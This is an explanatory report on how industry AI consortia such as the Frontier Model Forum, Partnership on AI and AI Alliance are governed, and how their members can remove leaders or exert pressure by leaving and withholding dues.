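# How industry AI consortia hold leaders to account when their conduct damages credibility

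## How AI consortia are run and who can dismiss their leaders

An industry AI consortium is a body through which several organisations (its members), usually competitors, pay for and direct shared work on artificial intelligence. They may produce safety practices, a technical standard, shared software or a joint position on legislation. Some consortia are nonprofit corporations with staff and a board, while others consist only of a press release and a list of company names. The leader is whoever speaks for the consortium, which may be its paid executive, the chair of its board, or the head of the company that started it (the convening firm).

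Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists technical reports on setting risk thresholds for the most capable models, a $12 million fund for outside safety research, and a March 2025 agreement under which member firms tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in their systems. The Partnership on AI, a charity with more than 100 partner organisations, writes guidance on topics such as synthetic media and the documentation of AI models. The AI Alliance, which formed around IBM and Meta, builds open-source tools and lobbies for open models.

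Very little of a consortium's work binds anyone outside it. A government adopts a consortium's safety threshold only if officials think it reflects technical judgement, and not merely what the companies would find cheap. Consortia can influence governments this way. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) notes that NIST, the US standards agency, cited one of the partnership's reports. A company that reports a weakness in its own model to five competitors has to believe that the people running the channel will not leak or use the information. The public cannot check most of what a safety body says about its members' models, so it relies on whether the people speaking for the body seem honest. This trust would matter even more if such bodies began to police their members, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly intend with a self-regulator modelled on the one for US brokers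 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

The members of a consortium share the trust placed in it, so one leader's misconduct, conflict of interest or dishonesty harms all of them. Broadly, five things can follow: the members vote the leader out, some members leave and stop paying, a neutral organisation takes over the consortium, an outside supervisor steps in, or the leader stays. Which of these are possible depends on who has the legal power to dismiss whom.

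### Three kinds of leader

Paid executives are the easiest leaders to remove because the board that hires them can ordinarily dismiss them without a wider vote, though a contract may add notice or severance. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, and Rebecca Finlay, chief executive of the Partnership on AI, hold jobs of this kind. They are officers, who run an organization day to day under its board. The board usually controls their pay too. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), its US tax filing for 2024, states that the directors approve the top salary using market data and record the process in their minutes.

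A board chair is a voting director whom fellow directors or the members have chosen for the post. Most chairs also have a day job at a member organisation. Eric Horvitz, the Partnership's founding chair, was chief scientific officer of Microsoft. In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which looks after shared standards for AI agents, appointed David Nalley of Amazon Web Services to chair its governing board. Colleagues who lose confidence in a chair can remove them from the post. The person may still keep their seat on the board, and their job at the company is not affected.

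The other members of a consortium have no vote on who heads a convening firm. If that person misleads the public, the other members can complain, ask the firm to send a different representative, or leave the consortium. Only the firm's board, and ultimately its shareholders, can dismiss its head. Because the heads of large AI developers are far better known than the people who run their consortia, their conduct is the most likely to embarrass a consortium, even though its rules have the least power over them.

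One person can also hold two of these positions at once. For example, an executive of a convening firm may chair the consortium's board. A vote can remove that person as chair, but the firm would still supply the money, the staff and quite possibly the next chair.

### What the legal forms mean

Most incorporated AI consortia in the United States take one of two forms, named after paragraphs of the tax code. A 501(c)(6) is a trade association that promotes the common business interests of its dues-paying members. A 501(c)(3) is a charity with an educational, scientific or other charitable purpose, and donors can typically deduct their gifts. The AI Alliance, which has one of each, explains the difference similarly to prospective members.

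A corporation's bylaws, which are its internal rules, determine who elects, suspends and removes directors and officers, whatever its tax status. In a trade association, the companies that pay dues commonly have votes or seats on the board. A charity's board, by contrast, can choose its own successors, and the organisations the charity calls partners or members may have no legal vote.

A third arrangement puts the consortium inside an existing foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation sits within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects. It has its own governing board and sells membership in tiers. In February 2026 it had 146 members, after adding 18 Gold and 79 Silver members. In consortia of this kind, the highest tier usually buys a seat on the governing board, while lower tiers share a few elected seats or have none. The consortium therefore has two layers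 of leaders, the chair of its own board and the Linux Foundation's executive director, Jim Zemlin, who answers to the Linux Foundation's board and not to the consortium's members.

Some alliances exist only as an announcement. They have no corporation, and so no directors, bylaws or dues. A company publishes a statement of purpose with other companies' names beneath it, and a steering committee may meet. Nobody can remove the leader because there is no office to remove them from, but members can withdraw their names and their staff's time. Some of these alliances acquire a legal form later. When the AI Alliance announced its two nonprofits, it already had a steering committee drawn from 20 organisations, which was to carry on as before. For any new alliance, including the Open Secure AI Alliance, it makes sense to check whether a legal entity exists before asking what its rules are.

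### The Frontier Model Forum: one company, one director

The Forum is a trade association incorporated in Delaware, and it is small given the size of its members. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the financial year to June 2024 and $3 million the following year. Those figures would fit a flat fee of $500,000 per company, with four founding members in the first year and six members after Amazon and Meta joined, but this is only an inference from the totals.

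To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must provide evidence that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. The company must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and publish its guidelines for managing them. It must have internal reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and it must support safety research, including third-party evaluations. It must also commit to taking part in the Forum's work and to funding it for at least three years. The page lists these as conditions of entry and gives no grounds for suspending or expelling a company that stops meeting them.

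The three-year commitment affects accountability because a company that loses confidence in the leadership after one year apparently owes two more years of fees. How strictly the commitment binds the company would depend on the membership agreement.

The Frontier Model Forum says its executive director is overseen by an operating board of representatives from member organisations. Siviq's *Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 6*, a copy of the Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, records a single class of voting members, each with the right to appoint one director, so the seats belong to companies. Turnover on the board is consistent with this. Jack Clark of Anthropic left in October 2023, and the same return lists Michael Sellitto, also of Anthropic, as a director. Anna Makanju and Nicklas Lundblad held the OpenAI and Google seats in the year the return covers; by the 2024–25 annual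 report, Sasha Baker and Owen Larter held them.

The directors appointed by the companies can dismiss the Forum's executive director without a wider vote. The directors themselves are much harder to remove. Each company can presumably replace its own appointee, but nothing in the return gives the other companies power to do so. If one company's director embarrassed the others, their practical course would be to ask that company to appoint someone else.

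The return lists five voting directors when only four companies had seats. The fifth appears to be Meserole, since the return marks him as both a director and an officer. That would give the executive a vote on the board that judges him, unless he stood aside because of the conflict of interest, though the four company directors could still outvote him. The later annual report lists six board members, one from each company, and does not include him.

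### The Partnership on AI: half companies, half not

The Partnership is a charity that began in 2016 with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. Its designers plainly worried that the companies funding it would dominate it. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page, the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations. At the start there were six of each, with Google and DeepMind taking turns in a shared seat. Companies give money as charitable contributions, which they cannot earmark for a programme. Directors approve the overall strategy but take no part in the findings of individual projects.

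A later revision further reduced the founders' control. Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* announced a plan to expand the board to 18 directors over three years, with help from a nominations committee. The revision also opened the company seats to firms other than the founders, while keeping the even split between company and non-company seats.

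On a full board of 18, nine directors come from companies and nine do not. If dismissing the chief executive takes a simple majority, the company directors can neither force her out nor protect her on their own. The Forum has no such check, since every company director there represents a frontier developer.

The powers of the Partnership's partners are much less clear. Once the board approves its application, a company makes an annual contribution in return for a place in the working groups and steering committees. It does not seem to get a vote on who governs, though the evidence is indirect. The tax form requires an explanation from any organisation that reports that it has members, or that members elect directors or must approve decisions, and the Partnership's return contains no such explanation. This probably means that the board fills its own seats and that "partner" is not a legal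 membership.

Directors do leave when their terms end. The Partnership on AI appointed three new directors to succeed three who had finished their terms, and thanked the outgoing directors, including Francesca Rossi, who had been there since the founding. Jerremy Holland succeeded Horvitz as chair, and the Partnership on AI has since announced new board leadership from BBC R&D, Capital One and the nonprofit sector. None of these changes was a dismissal, but fixed terms let a board part with a director without accusing anyone, if it can wait for the term to end.

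The partners also have influence through funding, which companies share with philanthropic funders. In 2025, corporate sources supplied 53% of the Partnership's revenue and philanthropic sources supplied 47%. The Forum's operating income comes only from its member firms.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, is listed as a director in both organisations' returns, but her position on each board depends on that organisation's rules. Microsoft appointed her to the Forum's board and controls her seat there. At the Partnership she holds one of the company seats, and the revised bylaws do not guarantee one to any founding company.

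### The AI Alliance: two boards and a policy vote

The AI Alliance has a charity for research and open-source software and a trade association for lobbying and commercial standards. Each has its own governing board, with authority over finance, legal affairs and the general running of the programme. A steering committee below the boards advises on strategy, and other committees handle operations and fundraising.

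Joining the charity is free, though the AI Alliance expects members to contribute time, talent or assets to at least one working group or project. The trade association charges dues, and its benefits vary by tier. Platinum members get a seat on the policy steering committee, which shapes the association's position on open models. Gold members get a vote for the policy committee. Silver members and start-ups get the baseline benefits of working groups, publicity, a logo on the site and attendance at events. The list of benefits does not include a vote for the association's directors at any tier.

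The governance summary is fairly detailed about projects. If a member-run project that the Alliance supports breaches its requirements, the Alliance reserves the right to seek a remedy, which the boards or their delegates must approve. Everyone who takes part must follow a code of conduct. But the summary contains no rules for electing or removing directors. It defines a member as an anchor sponsor of a major part of the programme, admitted through a "defined membership process" that it does not describe, yet the Alliance has more than 200 member organisations according to its website.

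Finding out who the directors are became harder during 2026. The association began with Anthony Annunziata of IBM and a representative of Meta as co-chairs, alongside directors from Aitomatic and ServiceNow. In June 2026 the AI Alliance listed three people on its board: Annunziata, Christopher Nguyen of Aitomatic and Jose Plehn of the data company BrightQuery. By August its *Leadership* page listed only Annunziata for the association and named him as chairman of the charity. On 29 November the page listed five directors for the charity, none of them described as chairman, and nobody for the association. The page gives no reason for the change. It may be out of date, and the association may still have directors. But a company considering paying Platinum dues that day could not have learned from the page which directors would be accountable to it.

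| Body | Legal form | Who picks the board | Who pays | Removal rule public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Trade association, 501(c)(6) | Each voting member appoints one director | Member firms | No |
| Partnership on AI | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Apparently the board itself, with a nominations committee | Companies (53%) and philanthropy (47%) in 2025 | No, but the bylaws are available on request |
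| AI Alliance, charity | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Not stated | No fee; members contribute work and resources | No |
| AI Alliance, association | Trade association, 501(c)(6) | Not stated; dues buy influence over policy only | Member firms | No |

### How an outsider can check

The best starting point for researching a US nonprofit is Form 990, the public return that most tax-exempt organisations file each year with the Internal Revenue Service. The news organisation ProPublica keeps a searchable database of these filings, including an entry for the Partnership, *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*.

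The useful pages are Part VI, on governance, and Schedule O, where the organisation has to explain some of its answers. In Part VI, the organisation reports whether it has members (line 6), whether members or anyone else can elect or appoint directors (line 7a), and whether any governance decision needs approval from people outside the board (line 7b). It also reports whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy, whether directors and senior staff must disclose their interests every year, and whether it monitors compliance (line 12). Other lines cover whether it has a written whistleblower policy (line 13) and whether the public can see its governing documents (line 19).

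According to the Forum's return for its first year, member companies choose the directors (lines 6 and 7a) but have no separate vote on what the directors decide (line 7b). The Forum answered yes to all three questions about conflicts of interest, and each board member must sign an annual statement agreeing to comply with the policy. It reported no written whistleblower policy. Tax law does not require either policy, as the form notes, and the Forum had only just begun to hire, so the lack of a whistleblower policy matters less than it would in an established body. It is still a gap, because staff are often the first to see a leader's misconduct, and a written policy tells them whom to approach when the leader is the problem.

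On line 19 the Forum replied that it had spent the year developing its governing documents, had put information about eligibility, structure and mandate on its website, and planned to do more. That falls short of publishing the bylaws. The Partnership offers more, at least in principle, stating in its return that its governing documents are available to the public "upon reasonable request". It also describes a conflict-of-interest policy requiring directors, officers and key employees to disclose a financial interest, and all the material facts, to the board or committee considering the transaction.

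Form 990 is of limited use here, mainly because it does not cover the removal of directors. A yes on line 7a shows that members choose directors, but the bylaws determine whether members can also remove them, by what majority, and whether misconduct must be proved. Where the bylaws have no rule, the default law of the state of incorporation applies. The form is also slow to appear. The Forum signed its return for the year to June 2024 in February 2025, and the Partnership's return for 2024 is dated November 2025, so a board can change completely before the public sees the filing.

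It is reasonable to ask competing companies to publish their consortium's bylaws. The AI-RAN Alliance, an industry group working on AI in mobile-phone networks, has put its own online. *AI RAN Alliance Bylaws* (2025) sets out the classes of membership, including those without a vote, and gives the board the power to admit members and set their fees. A company can read all this before it pays to join, whereas a company considering the Frontier Model Forum would have to ask for that group's rules.

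## The case for a written power to remove leaders

A company reviewing a consortium's bylaws should check for a clause on removing directors and officers. The case for such a clause is mostly practical. If a leader's conduct becomes a scandal and the bylaws contain no removal procedure, the members have to agree on one while also deciding what to do about the leader. The new procedure will look as though it was designed for that leader, whose lawyers will point this out. If the procedure is already written, the members only have to argue about the facts.

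A known procedure is also quick. Under the Rust Foundation's *Bylaws*, which govern the nonprofit behind the Rust programming language, two directors can call a special board meeting on two business days' notice. A written procedure can also guarantee the accused a hearing, which people improvising under pressure may skip. And it gives unhappy members an alternative to leaving. The Agentic AI Foundation charges $350,000 for Platinum membership, which guarantees each of eight companies a board seat, and lists the tier as not available. A Platinum member that left over the chair's conduct might lose its seat to another company before the chair was gone.

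The clause may also deter misconduct, since leaders who know that a few colleagues can quickly remove them have a reason to behave. Deterrence is the hardest part of the case to check, because a clause can go unused whether or not it influenced anyone's conduct.

### Officers, directors and the companies that send them

Boards usually need no reason to remove an officer, since it makes little sense for a board to have to keep delegating to someone it no longer trusts. The *Bylaws of Serial ATA International Organization*, the rules of a consortium for disk-drive connections, make it the directors' duty to "appoint and remove, employ and discharge" its officers. AI bodies follow the same pattern. PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, began at Meta and is now supported by a foundation. Under the charter of the PyTorch Foundation (2025), officers "serve at the discretion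 of the Governing Board".

The Coalition for Secure AI, whose founding sponsors include Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, publishes security practices for AI systems. It is a project of the standards body OASIS and follows OASIS's rules. The *Open Project Rules* (2022) allow the project's governing board to remove a chair "at any time by a Full Majority Vote", without showing misconduct. A sponsor's seat on that board belongs to the company, which can pass it to someone else.

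Some leaders are harder to remove than others. The Rust board can remove its chair by an ordinary vote, but it needs a supermajority to hire or fire the executive director. At the PyTorch Foundation, replacing the lead maintainer, the senior engineer on the main code, takes a vote of four-fifths of the governing board. Supermajority rules stop a temporary majority of companies from taking control of the staff or the software, but they also let a fairly small minority keep a bad leader in place.

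Directors are harder to remove than officers because someone other than the board chose them. If a bare majority of the board could expel colleagues at will, it could remove dissenters and overturn the members' elections. Bylaws therefore tend to treat directors and officers separately. For example, the *Corporate Bylaws* (2021) of the Connectivity Standards Alliance, which writes standards for connected devices, have one removal clause for directors and another for officers.

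A company that appoints a director directly can normally recall that director. A Platinum member of the Rust Foundation may remove its own director "for any reason, or for no reason", and each Platinum member of the OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts open-source infrastructure software, may "remove without cause and replace" its representative. The rationale is that the company paid for its seat on the board. If its competitors could recall its director, they could keep doing so until the company sent someone they liked.

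If a company stands by its director, the other five companies on a board like the Frontier Model Forum's need their own power to remove that person. Under the Rust Foundation's bylaws, the other directors may remove any director for misconduct by a supermajority vote. The company that sent the director keeps its seat and picks the replacement.

An employer can also end a directorship by dismissing the director. A Rust corporate director who leaves their company counts as having resigned from the board. LF AI & Data's *Election Process and Guidelines* (2024), which cover a Linux Foundation body for open-source AI projects, call for a new election when an elected leader leaves their company, and the winner serves only the rest of the term. This may be the most common way consortium leaders lose their posts over misconduct, and it does not require the consortium to vote on removal.

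### A removal clause, step by step

A removal rule must first establish who may start the process, and that must include people other than the accused. The OASIS rules are weak here because chairs call the governing board's meetings and run its votes, so a sole chair would organise the ballot on their own removal. The rules do allow a second chair, who could take over, and a board member shut out of a decision can appeal to the OASIS administrator. The PyTorch Foundation avoids the problem by letting any two members of its governing board call a special meeting.

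Ordinary members should also be able to demand a meeting, in case the whole board is protecting its chair. At OWASP (2024), a software security foundation, members with a tenth of the votes can demand a members' meeting, and the officers must send notice of it within thirty days. AI Forum New Zealand's *Charter Document* (2018) sets the threshold at a fifth of members. But the charter lets only the chair and the executive director convene the meeting and sets no deadline, so it is unclear what happens if neither acts on the request.

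That forum also shows that a vote may be able to remove one leader but not another. The forum has no corporate existence of its own and acts through NZTech, a technology industry association. AI Forum New Zealand's *Terms of Reference* (2024) still described this arrangement six years later. The forum's council elects the chair and could presumably replace them, but NZTech employs the executive director and only NZTech could end that employment.

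Notice periods for special board meetings are short. PyTorch requires 36 hours and Rust two business days, and both require the notice to state the meeting's purpose. OWASP's directors get 24 hours, and the notice "need not specify the purposes of the meeting", so a director could learn only on arrival that colleagues planned to remove them. Two days is enough for an emergency suspension but too short for a final vote, because most directors of a consortium have to consult their employers first. The ten business days that the New Zealand forum gives its members before a general meeting seem about right for a final vote.

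Suspending a leader during an inquiry protects the consortium without deciding the case. The Rust board can suspend a member company at once if a supermajority believes in good faith that the company is engaging in wilful misconduct, and the company's director then loses the right to attend and vote. The removal clause doesn't let the board suspend a director alone, so it would have to suspend the whole company to suspend one person. The New Zealand charter's chapter on discipline includes interim suspension.

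A good clause would suspend the person's access to information along with their vote. This is especially important in a body whose members tell one another about weaknesses in their models, and it also protects the inquiry. Rust Foundation directors may inspect and copy all its records for any purpose related to their position, and OWASP calls the same right "absolute". Unless the clause limits that right, an accused director could ask for the complaint file and find out who complained.

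Neither Rust's removal clause nor OWASP's requires an investigation. Both leave directors to judge a colleague on whatever they know, although some of them compete with the colleague's employer and others may depend on it for business. An outside investigator who has no member as a client should establish the facts and report them to the directors who have no conflict of interest. The clause should set a deadline and a budget for the investigation, because a consortium as small as the Frontier Model Forum can't pay for an open-ended one.

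The Rust Foundation gives member companies a right to reply to misconduct charges, but not directors. Before it expels a company for misconduct, the company gets thirty days' notice, written reasons and a chance to answer, with a lawyer if it wants one, at least five days before the decision takes effect. The clause on removing directors includes none of these protections, and OWASP's bylaws have the same gap. This is odd, because a director probably has more to lose from a finding of misconduct than a company does. One added sentence could extend the members' protections to directors.

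Somebody has to run the consortium in the meantime. At Rust, the vice-chair takes over from an absent chair, or the treasurer does if no vice-chair is available. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Corporate Governance Framework* (2023) requires the chair, vice-chair, treasurer and secretary to all come from different companies, so the stand-in is never a colleague of the person under investigation. OASIS projects with only one chair are at risk. When the chair leaves, the governing board can only choose a new one, and after 180 days without a chair the administrator may close the board.

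Finally, the clause should specify what the consortium will publish. PyTorch's board meets in private unless it votes otherwise. OASIS requires projects to post a note of each meeting's outcomes and keep their discussions in public archives, which would be a bad way to handle a complaint from a junior employee. Members could promise in advance to publish the result, the vote count, a short statement of the grounds and the successor's name, and to keep witnesses' evidence confidential. If the investigator rejects an allegation that was already public, the accused should also get a published finding.

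### Counting the votes on a six-seat board

On a board of six directors, each from a different company, a simple majority is four votes. Two-thirds of all seats is also four, so a two-thirds rule adds no protection. A three-quarters rule requires five votes, which lets two companies block a removal. If one of them is the leader's employer, the leader needs the support of only one other company.

The prpl Foundation, an open-source consortium, has a rule of this kind in its *Bylaws and Antitrust Policy*. Certain decisions need the approval of at least three-quarters of all Platinum directors once there are four or more of them.

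Most people would expect the leader's employer to recuse itself from the vote because of its conflict of interest. The number of votes then needed to remove the leader depends on whether the employer's seat still counts toward the total.

| Required majority | All six vote | Employer stands aside and leaves the count | Employer stands aside but stays in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
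| Two-thirds | 4 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Three-quarters | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Recusal can make a leader harder to remove. If the bylaws of a six-member board require "a majority of directors in office", a conflicted director who recuses still counts as in office, so removal still takes four votes, but only five directors can vote. The recusal has the same effect as a vote for the leader. Under a three-quarters rule, the remaining five have to be unanimous.

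OWASP's wording avoids this by leaving the accused director out of the count. It requires a majority of "the other Directors then in office", which on a six-seat board is three of five. Rust also excludes the accused but requires two-thirds, which on a board that size would be four of five. It separately requires two-thirds of the company directors and two-thirds of the five directors elected by the project's developers. If the accused is one of the developers' directors, three of the other four must agree, so the companies can't remove a developer on their own.

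A rule that counts only the directors present has the opposite weakness. On a six-seat board, four directors make a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, and three of those four form a majority. Rust and OWASP both reduce the quorum by one for each director disqualified from voting. With one director disqualified, three directors could hold a valid meeting under OWASP's general rule, and two of them could pass an ordinary resolution. OWASP's removal clause avoids this weakness because it counts directors in office.

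Abstentions can change the result too. For ordinary resolutions in its technical committees, OASIS defines a simple majority as more yes votes than no votes, ignoring abstentions. If four of six members attended and three abstained out of embarrassment, a single yes vote could pass the motion. Removing a chair at the Coalition for Secure AI requires a Full Majority, which OASIS's *Full Majority* (2008) defines as yes votes from more than half of all voting members, so a committee with six voting members always needs four.

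OASIS's *Special Majority* (2008) sets a stricter test for removing the chair of a technical committee. At least two-thirds of all voting members must vote yes and no more than a quarter may vote no, counting members who don't attend. On a six-seat committee, a vote of four to two fails because a third voted no, but four to one with one abstention passes. Two companies can therefore save the chair only if both vote no.

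All of this assumes one vote per company, but the convening firm may have more. For a year from September 2022, Meta had 1.2 times as many votes on PyTorch's governing board as everyone else combined, or about 55% of the total. No motion to replace an officer could have passed over Meta's opposition, and because a quorum required a majority of the voting power, the board could not hold a valid vote without Meta present. For another year from September 2024, the charter gave Meta 0.8 times as many votes as the others combined, or about 44% of the total. Every representative has had one vote since September 2025.

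A removal clause that requires "two-thirds" or "a majority" must also state whose votes make up the total and how abstentions and recusals affect it. A six-company board could use wording like this: "The directors may remove a director for cause by the votes of two-thirds of the directors then in office, leaving out of that number the director concerned and any other director from the same company." That would require four of the five remaining directors. The recusal rule should also cover alternates. Rust directors can name an alternate to attend and vote in their place, and a recused director's employer might try to regain its vote this way unless the clause expressly forbids it.

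### What counts as cause

Cause for removal is hard to define, and critics are right that a vague definition is dangerous. In the two fullest clauses, a few words determine whether conduct outside the foundation counts. Rust's covers breaches of the code of conduct, wilful misconduct and conduct contrary to the foundation's purpose, but only if the person did these things within the foundation and "in their capacity as Director". OWASP's covers any conduct "either within or without the Foundation" that is contrary to the foundation's interests.

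If the chair of an AI safety consortium misled a regulator about a model that their own company built, Rust's wording would probably not apply, because the chair did it in their day job, but OWASP's would. A body that depends on outsiders believing its chair seems to need the broader wording, because governments will not care whether the chair was acting for the consortium or the company. But OWASP's wording could also cover a director whose company merely lobbied against a law that the other members supported. A majority willing to read "interests" broadly could remove almost anyone, despite the requirement to show cause.

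A code of conduct for board members can narrow what counts as cause for removal. It would require them to declare financial interests and stand aside when these conflict, tell the truth in public about the consortium's work and the safety of their employers' products, protect what other members share in confidence, and cooperate with inquiries without punishing whoever complained. Cause would then mean a serious breach of the code, wherever it happened. Directors should sign the code when they take their seats, so that nobody can later claim not to have known the rules.

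The code should also be hard for the people it binds to change. At OWASP, adopting or amending the code of conduct requires the votes of two-thirds of the directors in office, which makes it harder for a few directors at a poorly attended meeting to rewrite it to target an opponent.

Some duties are simple enough that removing a leader for breaching them needs no vote. A member of the New Zealand forum's council who misses three meetings in a row without an accepted reason, or goes six months without taking part in a working group, automatically counts as having resigned. A consortium could treat a refusal to sign the annual conflict-of-interest statement in the same way. Dishonesty will never be that easy to establish, so in those cases the clause has to rely on the investigator and the vote.

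### Rivals and friends on the board

The members of an AI consortium compete with one another, and one might use the removal clause to hurt a rival. That motive is weaker when companies hold the seats. Under Rust's rules, a company whose director is voted out sends a replacement, so its rivals gain no votes, though they might still want the publicity. Keeping the complaint confidential until the investigator reports would help, as would requiring both the complaining company and the accused's company to recuse themselves. On a six-seat board, that leaves four directors, and both a simple majority and a two-thirds majority would take three votes.

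A clause that only removes a director may allow the employer to reappoint the same person at the next opportunity. When the forum expels a member company, the New Zealand charter bars other members from nominating that company's representative, who must wait twelve months before asking the council for permission to stand again. A similar bar for directors removed for misconduct would prevent their quick return.

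A more serious objection is that boards of colleagues rarely use the power. Directors of a consortium see one another often, their employers may buy chips or computing power from one another, and each can imagine facing the next complaint. The director who proposes a removal also bears all the awkwardness of an act that benefits every member. Even if the board does remove a leader, the removal may not last. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within days.

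Better drafting only partly solves this problem. It helps to let ordinary members demand a meeting, and to send any written complaint from two members automatically to an outside investigator, so that no director has to move against a friend just to get the facts. Short terms in office may do more. The New Zealand forum's council elects its chair every year, so members who have lost confidence in the chair can vote for somebody else within a year. A Rust chair serves two years and can win a second term. A safety body with the same terms could have a discredited spokesperson for up to two years before the next election.

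## The case for leaving and withholding money

A company that has lost confidence in a consortium's chair can stop paying without waiting for the next election. Supporters of this approach regard it as members' only real power. A vote to remove a leader needs a clause in the bylaws and the agreement of several competitors, but a company can withdraw without either, even from an alliance that has no bylaws.

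The economist Albert Hirschman set out the theory in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm or organisation that people rely on gets worse, they can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit reduces revenue, which gives managers a reason to find out what went wrong. Hirschman noticed that this only works if some people leave and others stay, because the organisation collapses before it can fix anything if everyone leaves at once, and managers get no signal if nobody does.

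Managers also pay more attention to a complaint from someone who might leave. But the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they are often the ones who would have complained loudest. Hirschman drew this conclusion from Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and the railway could cover its losses from the public treasury.

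The same thing can happen on a consortium's board. Suppose four of six directors want to remove the chair, which is just enough under a two-thirds rule. Two of those directors' companies then resign in protest. The remaining four directors are evenly split, and removal now takes three votes. The chair stays, but would have been removed if the two companies had voted before resigning.

### What trade associations show

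Members of a business association often pay different amounts but have equal votes. Egerod, Libgober and Thieme (2026), in *Who Governs the Business Association?*, found that 87% of about 1,000 US associations charged some members more than others. The highest rate was typically nearly four times the lowest, and the gap was wider in richer associations. Yet about three-quarters of the 112 associations whose governing documents they obtained gave their main class of members equal votes. The tax authority supplied only a third of the documents they had asked for, so this sample may not be typical.

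A large payer with one vote therefore gets much of its extra influence from the possibility that it will stop paying. Egerod and colleagues suggest that this threat can shape how an association is run without leaving much trace in its rules. They also doubt that paid executives often capture an association, since firms can leave so easily. *One Voice, But Whose Voice?* (2013) offers some indirect support. It covers 148 major trade associations, whose spending rose when the profits of their industry's four largest firms fell but did not follow the profits of the industry as a whole. This suggests that large firms control the agenda, but they might do so through board seats rather than because the association fears losing their dues.

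The evidence that departures lead to reform is weaker. Much of it comes from Responsible Care, a programme the US chemical industry's trade association started in 1989 to repair the industry's reputation. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, describes why the companies depended on one another's conduct. Outsiders could not easily tell a careful chemical company from a careless one, so other companies' shares also fell after the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people.

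For its first decade, the programme let members monitor themselves, and it had never expelled anyone for breaking the rules. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that dirtier companies tended to join and that members cut their toxic emissions no faster than non-members. Lenox points out that a company can escape a voluntary programme's punishment by leaving, which would have been a problem even with tougher rules. The leader's employer could likewise leave an AI consortium and stop paying its fees.

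Responsible Care eventually changed its leadership and added outside verification and a system for disciplining members. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the industry made these changes in response to critical research, after some initial resistance. This account comes from one of the researchers who did that work, but if it is right, public criticism led to changes that departures had not brought about.

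Companies may also have stayed for reasons that make a walkout unlikely. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* tested two explanations for why firms took part, using ten years of data from the chemical industry. The results fitted the explanation that firms wanted to sustain a generally useful institution, rather than get a benefit reserved for participants. A company with that motive would hesitate to leave over a bad leader, because its departure might destroy the institution.

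### Ways of withdrawing

Resignation is only one of several ways to put pressure on a consortium, and it is among the hardest to reverse.

| Form of pressure | What the consortium loses | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Resigning | Future fees and a participant | Its seat, its vote and access to shared information |
| Suspending its membership | Fees and participation for a stated period | Usually its vote during that period |
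| Not renewing | Fees from the next term onwards | The same as resigning, but only once the current term ends |
| Withholding a grant | Money beyond the ordinary dues | Often nothing, if the grant carries no vote |
| Withdrawing staff or technology | Engineers' time, computing power, future code | Influence over the technical work |
| Removing its name | Some credibility with outsiders | Publicity, and perhaps goodwill |

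Whether leaving or withholding money will work depends on what the company contributes. Joining the AI Alliance's charity is free, so a member's leverage there comes from its staff and its name. A company that supplies most of a project's engineers can do more harm by reassigning them than by withholding its dues. It usually can't take back code it has already released under an open-source licence, but it can stop maintaining that code.

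A company that withholds its dues in protest while remaining a member may still owe the money. It could also lose its vote shortly before the motion to remove the leader, because many bylaws give votes only to members in good standing.

A company can avoid some of this by suspending its membership, if the membership agreement allows it. It can state its condition for returning, such as an outside investigation, and rejoin once the board has met it. Hirschman placed boycotts on the border between exit and voice because the people who walk out promise to come back.

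### How many departures it takes

The effect of a departure depends on how many companies share the costs. Suppose two consortia each collect $6 million a year in fees and have $4.8 million in committed costs, such as salaries and research contracts. Each can lose $1.2 million before it runs short.

Six companies pay $1 million each to the smaller consortium. If one leaves, the remaining $5 million still covers the costs, but if two leave, the consortium is $800,000 short. The larger consortium has sixty members paying $100,000 each, and thirteen would have to leave before it fell short.

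In the six-member consortium, a critic of the leader needs only one ally to make a serious threat. But the leader's employer also needs only one ally to make a serious threat to leave if the others remove the leader. In the sixty-member consortium, thirteen companies have to act together before either side can make a serious threat, and each company knows that the consortium can manage without its $100,000.

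Tiered fees return the power to a few companies. Suppose ten of the sixty members pay $400,000 each and the other fifty pay $40,000 each, which still adds up to $6 million. Four large payers could then cause a shortfall, but it would take 31 small ones. Large members can also push small ones out. Egerod and colleagues describe how the Financial Services Roundtable, a US lobby group, restricted its membership to large banks and two payment networks in 2017, forcing out 37 firms. One of them was led by the chief executive who was about to become the group's chairman.

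Multi-year commitments delay the effect of any departure. If all six companies in the smaller consortium were bound for three years, as the Frontier Model Forum's members may be, the consortium would keep receiving the full $6 million until the agreements ended. If the agreements were staggered so that two ended each year, the next renewal could produce a shortfall sooner, but only if both companies were willing to leave. Reserves of $1.6 million would delay the effect further by covering an $800,000 gap for two years.

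A company can protect itself before joining by negotiating the right to leave early. For example, the agreement could let it leave without owing further fees if the board fails to open an outside investigation within sixty days of a written complaint from two members.

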